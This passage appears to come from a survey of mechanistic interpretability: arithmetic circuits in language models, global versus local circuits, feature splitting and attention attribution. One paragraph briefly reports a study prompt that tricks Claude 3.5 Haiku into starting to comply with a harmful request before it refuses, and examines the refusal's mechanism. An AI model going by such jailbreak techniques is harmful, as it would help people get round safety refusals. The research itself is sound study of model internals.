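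A swap is a fairer test of the formula, because it replaces one valid value with another. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for 6 plus 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. In one table of astronomical observations, it was active where a period had begun at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year 1995. That year is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's founding, so the final digits are 6 and 9. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as the formula requires.

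This is a single case, but it shows that one step of the circuit works far beyond the prompts used to find it. The step's effect depends on the context. The model completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 plus 5 push it towards answering 9, but they also contribute to features that use the 9 as an intermediate result.

### Wrong labels, and the model's own account

Even in this domain, the researchers made mistakes when they labelled features from passages of ordinary text. They labelled a feature for 6 plus 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because the next number in those passages ended in 5. The sum 7+8 should activate only the second kind of feature. They also had trouble telling how precise a rough-size feature was, and whether a feature was limited to certain inputs or those inputs were merely common in the data. They discovered these mistakes from the grids,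 but researchers can't draw such a grid for most other behaviours. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be much less reliable for features such as the dozens related to refusing a request.

Asking a model how it adds is no substitute for analyzing its circuits. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had arrived at 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Yet the graph for its answer contained the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The model described a correct way to add, but judging by the features in the graph, it probably used a different one. This doesn't prove that the model never carries, because a graph can miss steps hidden in error nodes or in attention.

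### A bag of heuristics

The idea for the grids came from earlier work on individual neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models: Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used prompts of the form "226 - 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and all four basic operations, and included only those that the model answered correctly.

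They first used activation patching to find the circuit. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. Keeping this circuit and replacing all other activations with their averages preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer relative to the highest score. Within those later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

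Many of these neurons activate in recognisable patterns. One in layer 24 activates when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or two equal numbers. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

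An automatic procedure compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that a heuristic should cover, and assigned the label if more than 60% of them matched. This gave labels to 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The researchers then tested the labels in two ways:

- Setting all the neurons for one heuristic to zero lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other prompts.
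- For each prompt, they listed the heuristics that should apply and removed neurons with those labels. This lowered accuracy much more than removing equally many neurons with other labels.

The second result is more persuasive because the labels alone determined which neurons to remove. However, a 60% match is a loose standard, and the researchers acknowledge that they defined the categories by what people can recognise. They also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. In Pythia-6.9B, heuristics already accounted for most of the accuracy at the earliest checkpoint where the model was good at arithmetic, and the final set emerged gradually.

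### Addition by trigonometry

A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave a more unified account. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which the earlier study had also used, and Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They began with how a model represents a number. The activations for successive numbers change partly along a straight line and partly in cycles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They therefore modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a fixed matrix applied to nine values: $a$ itself, and for each of the four periods $T$,

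$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call this a generalised helix. They propose that the model adds two numbers by adding angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On a dial with period 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. These add up to 1.5 turns, so the hand stops at half a turn, the position of 5. On a dial with period 100, the angles add up to 0.95 of a turn, the position of 95. The positions of 94 and 95 are 36 degrees apart on the period-10 dial but only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 dial. The period-10 dial is therefore suited to finding the last digit, and the period-100 dial to estimating rough size.

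To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real activation for the right number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer.

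They couldn't isolate how the MLPs build the helix for the sum. Adding two angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires products:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

However, a neuron's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, and the same obstacle causes the parallelogram constraint. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, lookup-table features perform this step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identity, but they have no direct evidence.

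### How far the two accounts agree

The two studies share two models, so differences between models can't explain why one study found a bag of heuristics and the other a clock. Much of the difference is in how the studies describe what they found. For example, a neuron that responds to results ending in 5 is active at every tenth number, so it is both a heuristic and a cycle with period 10. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the clock method. But some features, such as those for numbers that begin with certain digits, don't fit the clock method because they don't recur in regular cycles.

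The clock account is also narrower. The helix was a poorer description than a generic one of the same size when GPT-J had to divide by 5 or multiply by 1.5, and it had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. An exact clock would always give the right sum, so it can't explain the fifth of the sums that GPT-J gets wrong. It therefore seems safer to treat the clock as a pattern found in many of the heuristics than as the procedure behind all of them.

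*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports parts of both accounts. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that use these cycles to compute sums. But the researchers had to use a scaling factor of 10 to change the model's answers through the cyclic features, which suggested to them that later layers don't rely on those features alone.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama-3 models use the same heuristic neurons for plain sums, Python code and word problems, and found a set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. When the 8-billion-parameter model solved an addition or subtraction problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost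 none. But the shared neurons are in late layers and help produce the answer, so the copied activations may simply contain the right answer. Even among the shared neurons, only 54% of those for addition were labelled with exactly the same kinds of heuristic in all three formats, and at most 25% were for each of the other operations.

Both papers use Llama models released in 2024, so they don't show how more recent models add. Other training may well lead to other methods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds the cycles in the number representations of many different models, but reports that models trained from scratch on sums of single-token numbers can learn different strategies depending on the optimiser. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained on multiplication that explicitly represents the carry when the problems are in a suitable format. According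 to the paper, this is compatible with the heuristics in large models, because their training data never required systematic carrying.

How a model splits numbers into tokens probably matters too. The models in the two earlier studies read each small number as one token, so they have no separate digits to line up in columns. Both groups of researchers caution that models reading one digit at a time may add differently.

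### Is a list of heuristics a rule?

A critic could say that a bag of heuristics is just a long symbolic rule. It is finite and has a stated domain, and each heuristic connects a condition people can name to an effect on the answer.

The board game Othello is a good case for this view. Nikankin and colleagues cite a 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, on a language model trained to predict legal moves, and they accept that heuristics could be fully reliable there. A move is legal if the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs against one of the player's own. We can write this rule as about a thousand patterns, each specifying an empty square, a direction and a number of opposing discs. A move is legal exactly when at least one pattern applies, so a complete list of heuristics is possible, though the network's own heuristics may differ from these patterns.

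Addition is different because each heuristic adds support to a set of possible answers. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 promotes 158 no more than 159, so the answer depends on how strongly every active neuron promotes each number. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama-3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristics applied to the prompts it got wrong, but their neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less. A list of the heuristics' conditions would therefore need to include these strengths to predict which sums the model gets wrong.

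Including the strengths makes the list very long. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 4,587 neurons, about 1% of those in GPT-J, were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. They described each neuron's input using a formula with 27 fitted numbers. Describing the model's behaviour on 10,000 sums this way takes about 124,000 numbers, which is longer than a table of the model's answers.

Another reply is that a rule assembled from pieces tends to fail where the pieces meet. Some of these failures would come from the labels. Nikankin and colleagues' procedure would label a neuron active for numbers from 105 to 205 as covering 100 to 200, and a rule based on that label would be wrong at both ends. Other failures could come from the model itself. If the path in Claude 3.5 Haiku that estimates the rough size of the sum were off by more than five, combining its estimate with a correct last digit would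 give an answer wrong by ten.

The evidence for this second kind of failure is weak. Nikankin and colleagues linked the errors they examined to weak promotion of the right answer and did not test whether errors cluster at boundaries. An answer that is wrong by ten could also come from a missed carry, and *The Shape of Addition* (2026) interprets off-by-one digits as missed carries.

To find out whether the list is a good rule, researchers would have to measure its fidelity by replacing the neurons with their descriptions and comparing the answers. Nikankin and colleagues kept the real neurons, so the 96% they report doesn't measure this. Kantamneni and Tegmark came closest by replacing the inputs of the most important neurons with fitted formulas. The formulas gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs, even with 27 numbers for each neuron.

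## From one prompt to all prompts: local and global circuits

Researchers could check the features for addition on every sum in the domain, but most behaviours have no complete list of inputs to check. Someone studying how a model names capitals or refuses requests has attribution graphs for a few prompts, and a graph that accurately describes the model's computation on one prompt may poorly describe its computation on another.

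### Local and global circuits

A local circuit, such as an attribution graph, describes one run of the model. A global circuit would consist of units and connections that hold on every input. The distinction is older than circuit analysis. Sawant and Krejčí describe LIME, a widely used method for explaining a single prediction. It varies the input slightly and fits a simple linear model to the results. Like an attribution graph, the linear model is valid only near that input.

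Many published circuits fall between local and global, because researchers found them on a large number of sentences built from a few templates. For example, the GPT-2 circuit of Wang and colleagues supports the procedure "discard any name that occurs twice and output the one that remains". *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) adds the sentence "Mary was happy" to the middle of a prompt in which John gives someone a drink. Both names now occur twice, so the procedure gives no answer, although a human reader can still tell that it is Mary. With another sentence about Mary, her name occurs three times and John's twice, and a procedure that suppresses the most repeated name would wrongly answer "John". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the circuit itself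 failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

Transcoders seemed to offer a way to a global circuit through virtual weights, which are the same on every prompt. For features $s$ and $t$ of a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight combines everything that $s$ writes to the residual stream before $t$ reads from it:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} f_{\text{dec},s}^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot f_{\text{enc},t}$$

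A complete table of virtual weights would be a wiring diagram of the replacement model, except for the connections that run through attention heads.

### Interference and a correction for it

The table contains far too many connections. A transcoder with 10 million features has tens of trillions of pairs. The features' vectors overlap in the residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight. Many of these weights are interference between features that never act together on real text.

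In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

One remedy is to keep only the features that are active in a small domain, which worked for addition. Another is to adjust each weight according to how often the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues call their version target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

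$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t z_s]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\; V_{st}$$

The averages run over the tokens of a large sample of text. The fraction is the average activation of the source, with each token counted in proportion to how active the target is there. Three invented pairs show what the correction does:

| Virtual weight | Behaviour on real text | Fraction | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | source and target are never active together | 0 | 0 |
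| 0.1 | source is at 5 whenever the target is active | 5 | 0.5 |
| −3.0 | source always silences the target | 0 | 0 |

The correction rightly removes the weight of 2.0, which is interference. It also removes the weight of −3.0, although that connection may be the main reason the target stays off. Co-activation statistics can't distinguish a source that suppresses the target from one that is unrelated to it. Attribution graphs have a similar limitation because they show only active features.

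Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights received high TWERA scores. The correction filters out interference, but it can also move a weak connection, such as the one with a weight of 0.1, to the top of the list because its two features tend to appear in the same text. Features for "Eiffel" and "Paris", for example, would often be active together even if one barely affected the other.

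TWERA scores also depend on the sample of text. Two features that are never active together in the sample get a score of zero, but a virtual weight of 2.0 between them still has its full effect on an unusual prompt that activates both. A circuit filtered by TWERA is therefore global only for text that resembles the sample.

The correction still helped. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the games feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense. A feature for ultimate frisbee stayed on the list, and many unrelated features dropped out.

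They also report success with Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for harmful requests, whose global inputs were features for various specific kinds of harm. These connections give part of a general rule, that the model treats a request as harmful if it belongs to one of several categories. But the weights don't show how strongly a category must be active to count, or how categories combine. They found most global connections hard to understand.

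### Features that are too specific

A global circuit also needs units that mean the same thing on every prompt. The graphs so far contain many features labelled "say X", which promote a particular word. To see how general these features are, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A feature that simply meant "say 'during'" would be active on all twelve, but every feature they found was active on only some of them.

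This is feature splitting, in which the dictionary contains several narrow features where a person would expect one broad one. The features also became less general as the transcoder grew. The sparsity penalty probably explains much of this. A small dictionary might represent a sentence about a war with one feature for "say 'during'" and another for military history. A larger dictionary has room for a single feature that means "say 'during' in military history". Using this one feature instead of two lowers the penalty because fewer features are active.

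Splitting can also leave gaps in the broader features, a problem known as feature absorption. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles, which have features of their own. Suppose a researcher finds a strong virtual weight from this feature to one for American geography and states the rule "US cities activate American geography". The US-cities feature would not support this rule for New York, even if the model treated New York like any other city.

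Smaller transcoders would have more general features but would capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues think the remedy is a dictionary with several levels of generality, so that a broad feature can exist alongside its narrower versions. Other researchers have proposed sparse autoencoders of this kind, called Matryoshka autoencoders.

For now, researchers get around splitting by grouping features into supernodes by hand. The groups can be quite mixed. To explain why the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", Ameisen and colleagues put the following into a single supernode:

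- features for the name "Michael",
- a feature for the pair of tokens "Michael Jordan",
- features for other celebrities,
- polysemantic features, including one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

The grouping is reasonable for that prompt, where all these features help the model identify the player. But a shared label can hide differences between graphs. If someone drew a box marked "say 'during'" in the graphs for all twelve prompts, the mechanism would look identical in each, even though no feature was in every box. As Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, this makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises.

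### Grouping features by their behaviour on several prompts

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) replace the researcher's judgement with fixed rules. They start from the attribution graph for one prompt and have a language model write four or five probes, which are similar prompts about related concepts. They then record where each feature in the graph is active on the probes.

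In Gemma-2's graph for the question about the state containing Dallas, for example, one feature was active on "is". On the probes, it was also active on "the" and "as", and each time the word "capital" came soon after. The rules therefore label it "say capital", though the original prompt alone might have suggested a feature for the word "is". Features with the same label and the same kind of role form a supernode.

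The method sorted 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight supernodes. The replacement score, counting only grouped features, was 0.53, compared with 0.30 for a human-annotated version. Part of that advantage comes from size, since the human-annotated version contained only 21 features.

A swap test gives better evidence that the labels are right. Birardi and Paulo made a graph for a city in each of the 50 US states. For each pair of states, they suppressed the labelled features from one graph, amplified those from the other, and checked whether the model now named the second state's capital. They did the same for three other kinds of two-step question, using the rules they had developed on capitals:

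| Question | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled ones. Each success rate counts the best result from several combinations of supernodes and amplification strengths, so all the figures are higher than a single fixed intervention would give. The random sets were scored the same way, so this can't explain the gap.

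In swaps with Dallas as the target, the automatic groups worked for 40 of the other 49 states, and the human-made groups for Dallas worked for 38. The automatic groups seem about as good as the human ones for this purpose, and they take much less effort to make.

Like the Dallas swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, these results support a rule for one sentence frame. They show that groups with corresponding labels play corresponding roles in 50 versions of that frame, but not that the groups share any features across versions. How well the method works also seems to depend on the subject, since among the other questions, the swap failed four times out of five for paintings.

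Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, look for individual features that recur across prompts. They used per-layer transcoders for three open models to build graphs for questions about sport, politics and culture whose answers depend on the year. In each graph they kept the influential features at the tokens that state the year, then identified which of these were common to all the graphs and which were common to all the graphs for a given year.

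Thirty-one features were common to all years in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They were in layers 4 to 7 and responded to patterns such as numbers beginning with "20". The features linked to particular years included one for language about the coronavirus pandemic.

Govindan and colleagues reversed the sign of the 31 common features' activations and compared the probabilities of two kinds of answer, those that state the year and those that refer to the present. For 2020, answers stating the year were ahead by 0.052 before the reversal and behind by 0.036 after it. Ablating 31 randomly chosen features instead left these answers ahead by 0.050. The common features therefore help tie the model's answers to a date.

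But some overlap was almost guaranteed, because all the prompts contain a four-digit year beginning with "20" and the researchers looked only at the tokens for that year. Features for such numbers would appear in every graph even if the model recalled sports results and election winners in completely different ways. Taking the features common to all graphs can also miss a shared mechanism. For example, applying this method to the twelve "during" prompts would find no feature that promotes the word "during".

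### One task, several circuits

Splitting is a property of the dictionary, but the model's own computation might also vary from prompt to prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility without using transcoders. When an attention head attends from one token to another, the paper's method looks for the few contributions from earlier components, called signals, whose removal would stop the head from doing so. The method traces these signals back through the model, starting from the components that directly affect the answer, to produce a circuit for a single prompt.

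They applied it to completing a sentence with the right name. Their prompts used 15 different wordings and two orders of names, and they compared each pair of circuits by the share of connections the two had in common. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each order of names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more, smaller clusters, grouped mostly by wording.

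An important name-mover head in GPT-2 appeared in both clusters but received very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is "Kelly", the second of the two names. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", which makes the name mover attend to "Kelly" and copy it.

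In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer, Justin, comes first, so that signal would pick out the wrong name. Here the name mover relies on more general signals for parallel or repeated structure.

Someone who traced only the sentence about Jack and Kelly might conclude that the model outputs the second name in the pair. Even if the circuit is correct for that prompt, this rule would predict "Daniel" for the other sentence, where the model answers "Justin". The behavioural rule "output the name that occurs once" covers both sentences, but neither circuit alone shows how the model follows it on both.

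Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in a multilingual model. The circuits clustered first by the order of names and then by language. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the clusters. A language model wrote and judged the descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the test for having a meaningful one. The method also does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

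### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a difference between circuits implies a difference in how the model computes. They needed a task in which the inputs vary but the required computation stays the same, so they had the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. The prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model should next repeat the target.

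The words in each prompt came either from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. For each of the five conditions, the researchers extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The extraction method starts with all the connections between attention heads and MLPs. It removes a connection if replacing the activations passing through it with those from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output.

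Repeating the extraction with new words from the same frequency band changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band did. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had on average 38.5% of their combined connections in common, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands. The circuits had looked specialised because only 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in the circuits for all five conditions.

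The researchers then ran each circuit on the other conditions. In the largest model, circuits averaged 88% accuracy in their own condition and 86% in the others. But circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer words, while circuits for rare words reached 92% on more common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger and containing most of the connections in the others. In a second task, on matching a verb to its subject, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

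Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to nearly match the full circuit's accuracy in all models above 70 million parameters. In the largest model, connections that appeared in all five recovered only 14% of that accuracy. Redundancy is the likely explanation. If a model can send the same information along several routes, the extraction method can remove any one of them without much effect, and a small difference in the inputs determines which route remains.

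They also copied the model's internal state at the last token from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. This is little evidence of how the model found the answer, because the copied states came from late layers, where they may already contain it.

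This negative result is informative only if the tests can detect a real difference, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLPs for the table. In these six models, the circuits extracted for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, while repeated extractions for the same rule shared 79%. A circuit's accuracy fell from nearly 100% on its own rule to 58% on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they differ as much as copying and table lookup.

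How researchers score a circuit also affects how similar circuits appear. Many studies identify the important components and keep every connection leading out of them. Under this method, the connections common to all five conditions seemed to account for nearly all of the largest model's performance. When the researchers kept only those shared connections, accuracy was 0.85 lower. Keeping the extra connections can make an incomplete circuit look complete and hide the differences between circuits.

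### One mechanism or several

The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Changing how common the words are leaves the copying task the same, whereas changing the order of the names changes which clues identify the answer, so a model might well use different clues. The studies also examined different levels of detail. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared connections between whole components and say they did not test for differences in the features inside a component. Franco and colleagues found their clearest difference in the signals that reached the same head.

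Each reading is therefore probably true of some tasks. For copying, one mechanism looks different because of how the extraction method selects among equivalent routes. For choosing a name, GPT-2 probably does use different clues depending on the order. The evidence for the second claim is less complete because, as Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuit from one group of prompts works on the other. Another test would be to remove the "second item" signal from both kinds of sentence. If the mechanisms differ, this should harm the model's answer about Jack and Kelly far more than its answer about Justin and Daniel.

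If the variation comes from the measurement, one rule may describe the computation on every prompt, and the problem is to find units that make it visible. If the model instead switches between mechanisms, the rule needs conditions, such as the order of the names, that specify when each mechanism applies.

Circuits made of transcoder features are harder to judge, because the dictionary is another source of variation. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether such circuits vary as theirs do. Suppose a researcher took the features that promote "during" on six of the twelve prompts and found that they did not produce the word on the other six. The model might use different mechanisms, or the dictionary might have split one mechanism into narrow features. Repeating the test with transcoders of several sizes would help distinguish these explanations, because only the dictionary would change.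 If the features carried over better in a smaller dictionary, at least some of the failure would have come from splitting.

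## What the graph leaves out: attention and inactive features

An attribution graph can trace an output back to the right word in the prompt without showing the condition under which the model writes that output, no matter how general the graph's features are. A behavioural rule has to state that condition. The condition is missing from the graph when it works by directing attention or by keeping a feature inactive, because the graph has no edges for either effect.

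### The right word without the reason

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In Ameisen and colleagues' graph, features for the earlier "Sally" connect directly to "say Sally" features and to the output. The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". If the text had also mentioned an Uncle Bob, the graph would not explain why the model didn't write "Bob". Researchers had already explained this behaviour in small attention-only models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could seem like a step backwards.

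The graph for a multiple-choice question leaves out even more. Asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B and to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The only rule it yields is "answer B", which doesn't help with questions that have a different answer. Investigating further by hand, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer.

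Both gaps arise because the method holds attention fixed so that the effects in the graph stay linear. Suppose "Aunt" causes a head to put a weight of 0.9 on "Sally". The 0.9 becomes a fixed multiplier in the edge from "Sally" to "say Sally", and no edge shows that "Aunt" caused it.

Holding attention fixed can also change the result of an intervention. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that tricks Claude 3.5 Haiku into spelling out a dangerous word and starting to comply with a harmful request. The model then begins its next sentence with "However" and refuses to continue. When the researchers set features for the start of a new sentence to zero and kept attention fixed, the model mostly refused directly, without "However". When they let attention respond, the model kept complying. An experiment with fixed attention would therefore have given the wrong idea of what these features do.

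### Attributing attention to pairs of features

The proposed repair is to break down the attention score itself. Write the residual stream at the current position as a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with activations $z_i$, and the stream at the earlier position as a sum of directions $d_j$ with activations $z'_j$. Leaving out constants and reconstruction errors, a head's score is

$$x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z'_j \,\big(d_i^T W_{QK}\, d_j\big)$$

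Each term belongs to a pair of features. If a feature for "the current token is Aunt" has activation 2, a feature for "the previous token was Aunt" has activation 3, and the factor in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing. So a pair can express the two-part condition that the graph omitted.

The drawback is the number of feature pairs. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 terms for a single pair of positions. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, counting each token with itself, which makes 2.1 million terms per head and about 300 million across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Doubling the number of active features would quadruple the total.

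The terms also explain only a token's score, but its attention weight depends on the scores of all the other tokens too. In a 20-token text, a token with a score of 4 gets a weight of 0.74 if every other score is 0, but only 0.43 if one other token also scores 4, even though the first token's terms are the same in both cases.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added these pairs to attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also needed to know which heads carried each edge, but the number of possible chains of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. They therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. This gives up the linear effects through MLPs that made transcoders attractive, and the edges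 may hold only for inputs close to the prompt being studied.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovered the missing condition. At the first "Sally", features for a first name direct attention to features for a title before a name, and attention heads copy over the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" from the attention scores of 3% to 10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The model therefore seems to repeat "Sally" partly because it is an aunt's name, and not only because it followed the same word earlier.

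For the multiple-choice question, the researchers found that certain attention heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features in any context, and more strongly when the model is about to answer such a question. They tested this by suppressing these features on option B and activating them on A or C, and they report that the results support the mechanism. The "correct answer" features seem to come partly from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for the end of the war in the question, but error nodes hide the rest of the computation. The graph now shows why the model chose the option it had marked as correct, but only part of how it marked that option.

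The method also uncovered an unexpected mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, much of the input comes from similar features on "banana", which doesn't explain the opposite answers. One set of attention heads attends to "banana" and carries this information when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' attention scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, so they may perform a fairly general check of whether two things match.

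Kamath and colleagues list several remaining problems. They have no automatic way to identify which other tokens competed for a head's attention, and they set aside the effect of word order. If a text names two aunts, for example, their account doesn't explain why the model would choose the one mentioned more recently.

### From a pair of features to a rule about a head

A pair of features found on one prompt can still suggest the wrong rule. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined attention heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a wide range of text. The model splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second part to the first. The feature pairs on individual examples suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986,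 a cutoff that neither the feature pairs nor the attention patterns had revealed. The same head also links the parts of long words and connects one line break to the previous one, so a rule about years would cover only part of what it does.

Another head appeared to suppress matches between a place and its country. In 98% of 185 sentences that each listed four cities from one country and one from abroad, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. Many of the head's examples from ordinary text didn't clearly fit this rule.

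One puzzling example turned out to be related to the rule. The head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had written features for Zambia at the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A rule based only on the words at the two positions would miss this, because the condition depends on features that another head has moved to the position of "a".

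The head that selects multiple-choice answers is harder to describe. In ordinary text, it seems to find and copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, but the features involved differ each time. Luger and colleagues say they don't have a hypothesis precise enough to test on every example.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to make the problem smaller. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, they trained GPT-2 further with a penalty on attention links. Only 0.22% of the links remained active, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. For the tasks they studied in GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter model, the resulting circuits needed up to four times fewer heads. However, these circuits explain the retrained model, and the original may have computed similar outputs in a different way.

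Another approach replaces attention as well as the MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In these graphs, sparse attention units have their own nodes, and each node lists the feature pairs that direct its attention. Each unit copies a single direction, which is relatively easy to interpret. The part that determines which tokens the unit attends to is harder to simplify. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that performance dropped when this part had fewer dimensions than in the original heads.

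*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the weights instead of the activations. In one attention layer of a four-layer model, this gives 15 components on the query side and 48 on the key side, so there are only 720 possible pairs. One pair is responsible for much of the attention to recent tokens in several heads, and ablating its query component greatly reduced this attention. The components are therefore a more natural unit than the head for this behaviour. The model has only 67 million parameters, and a larger one may need far more components.

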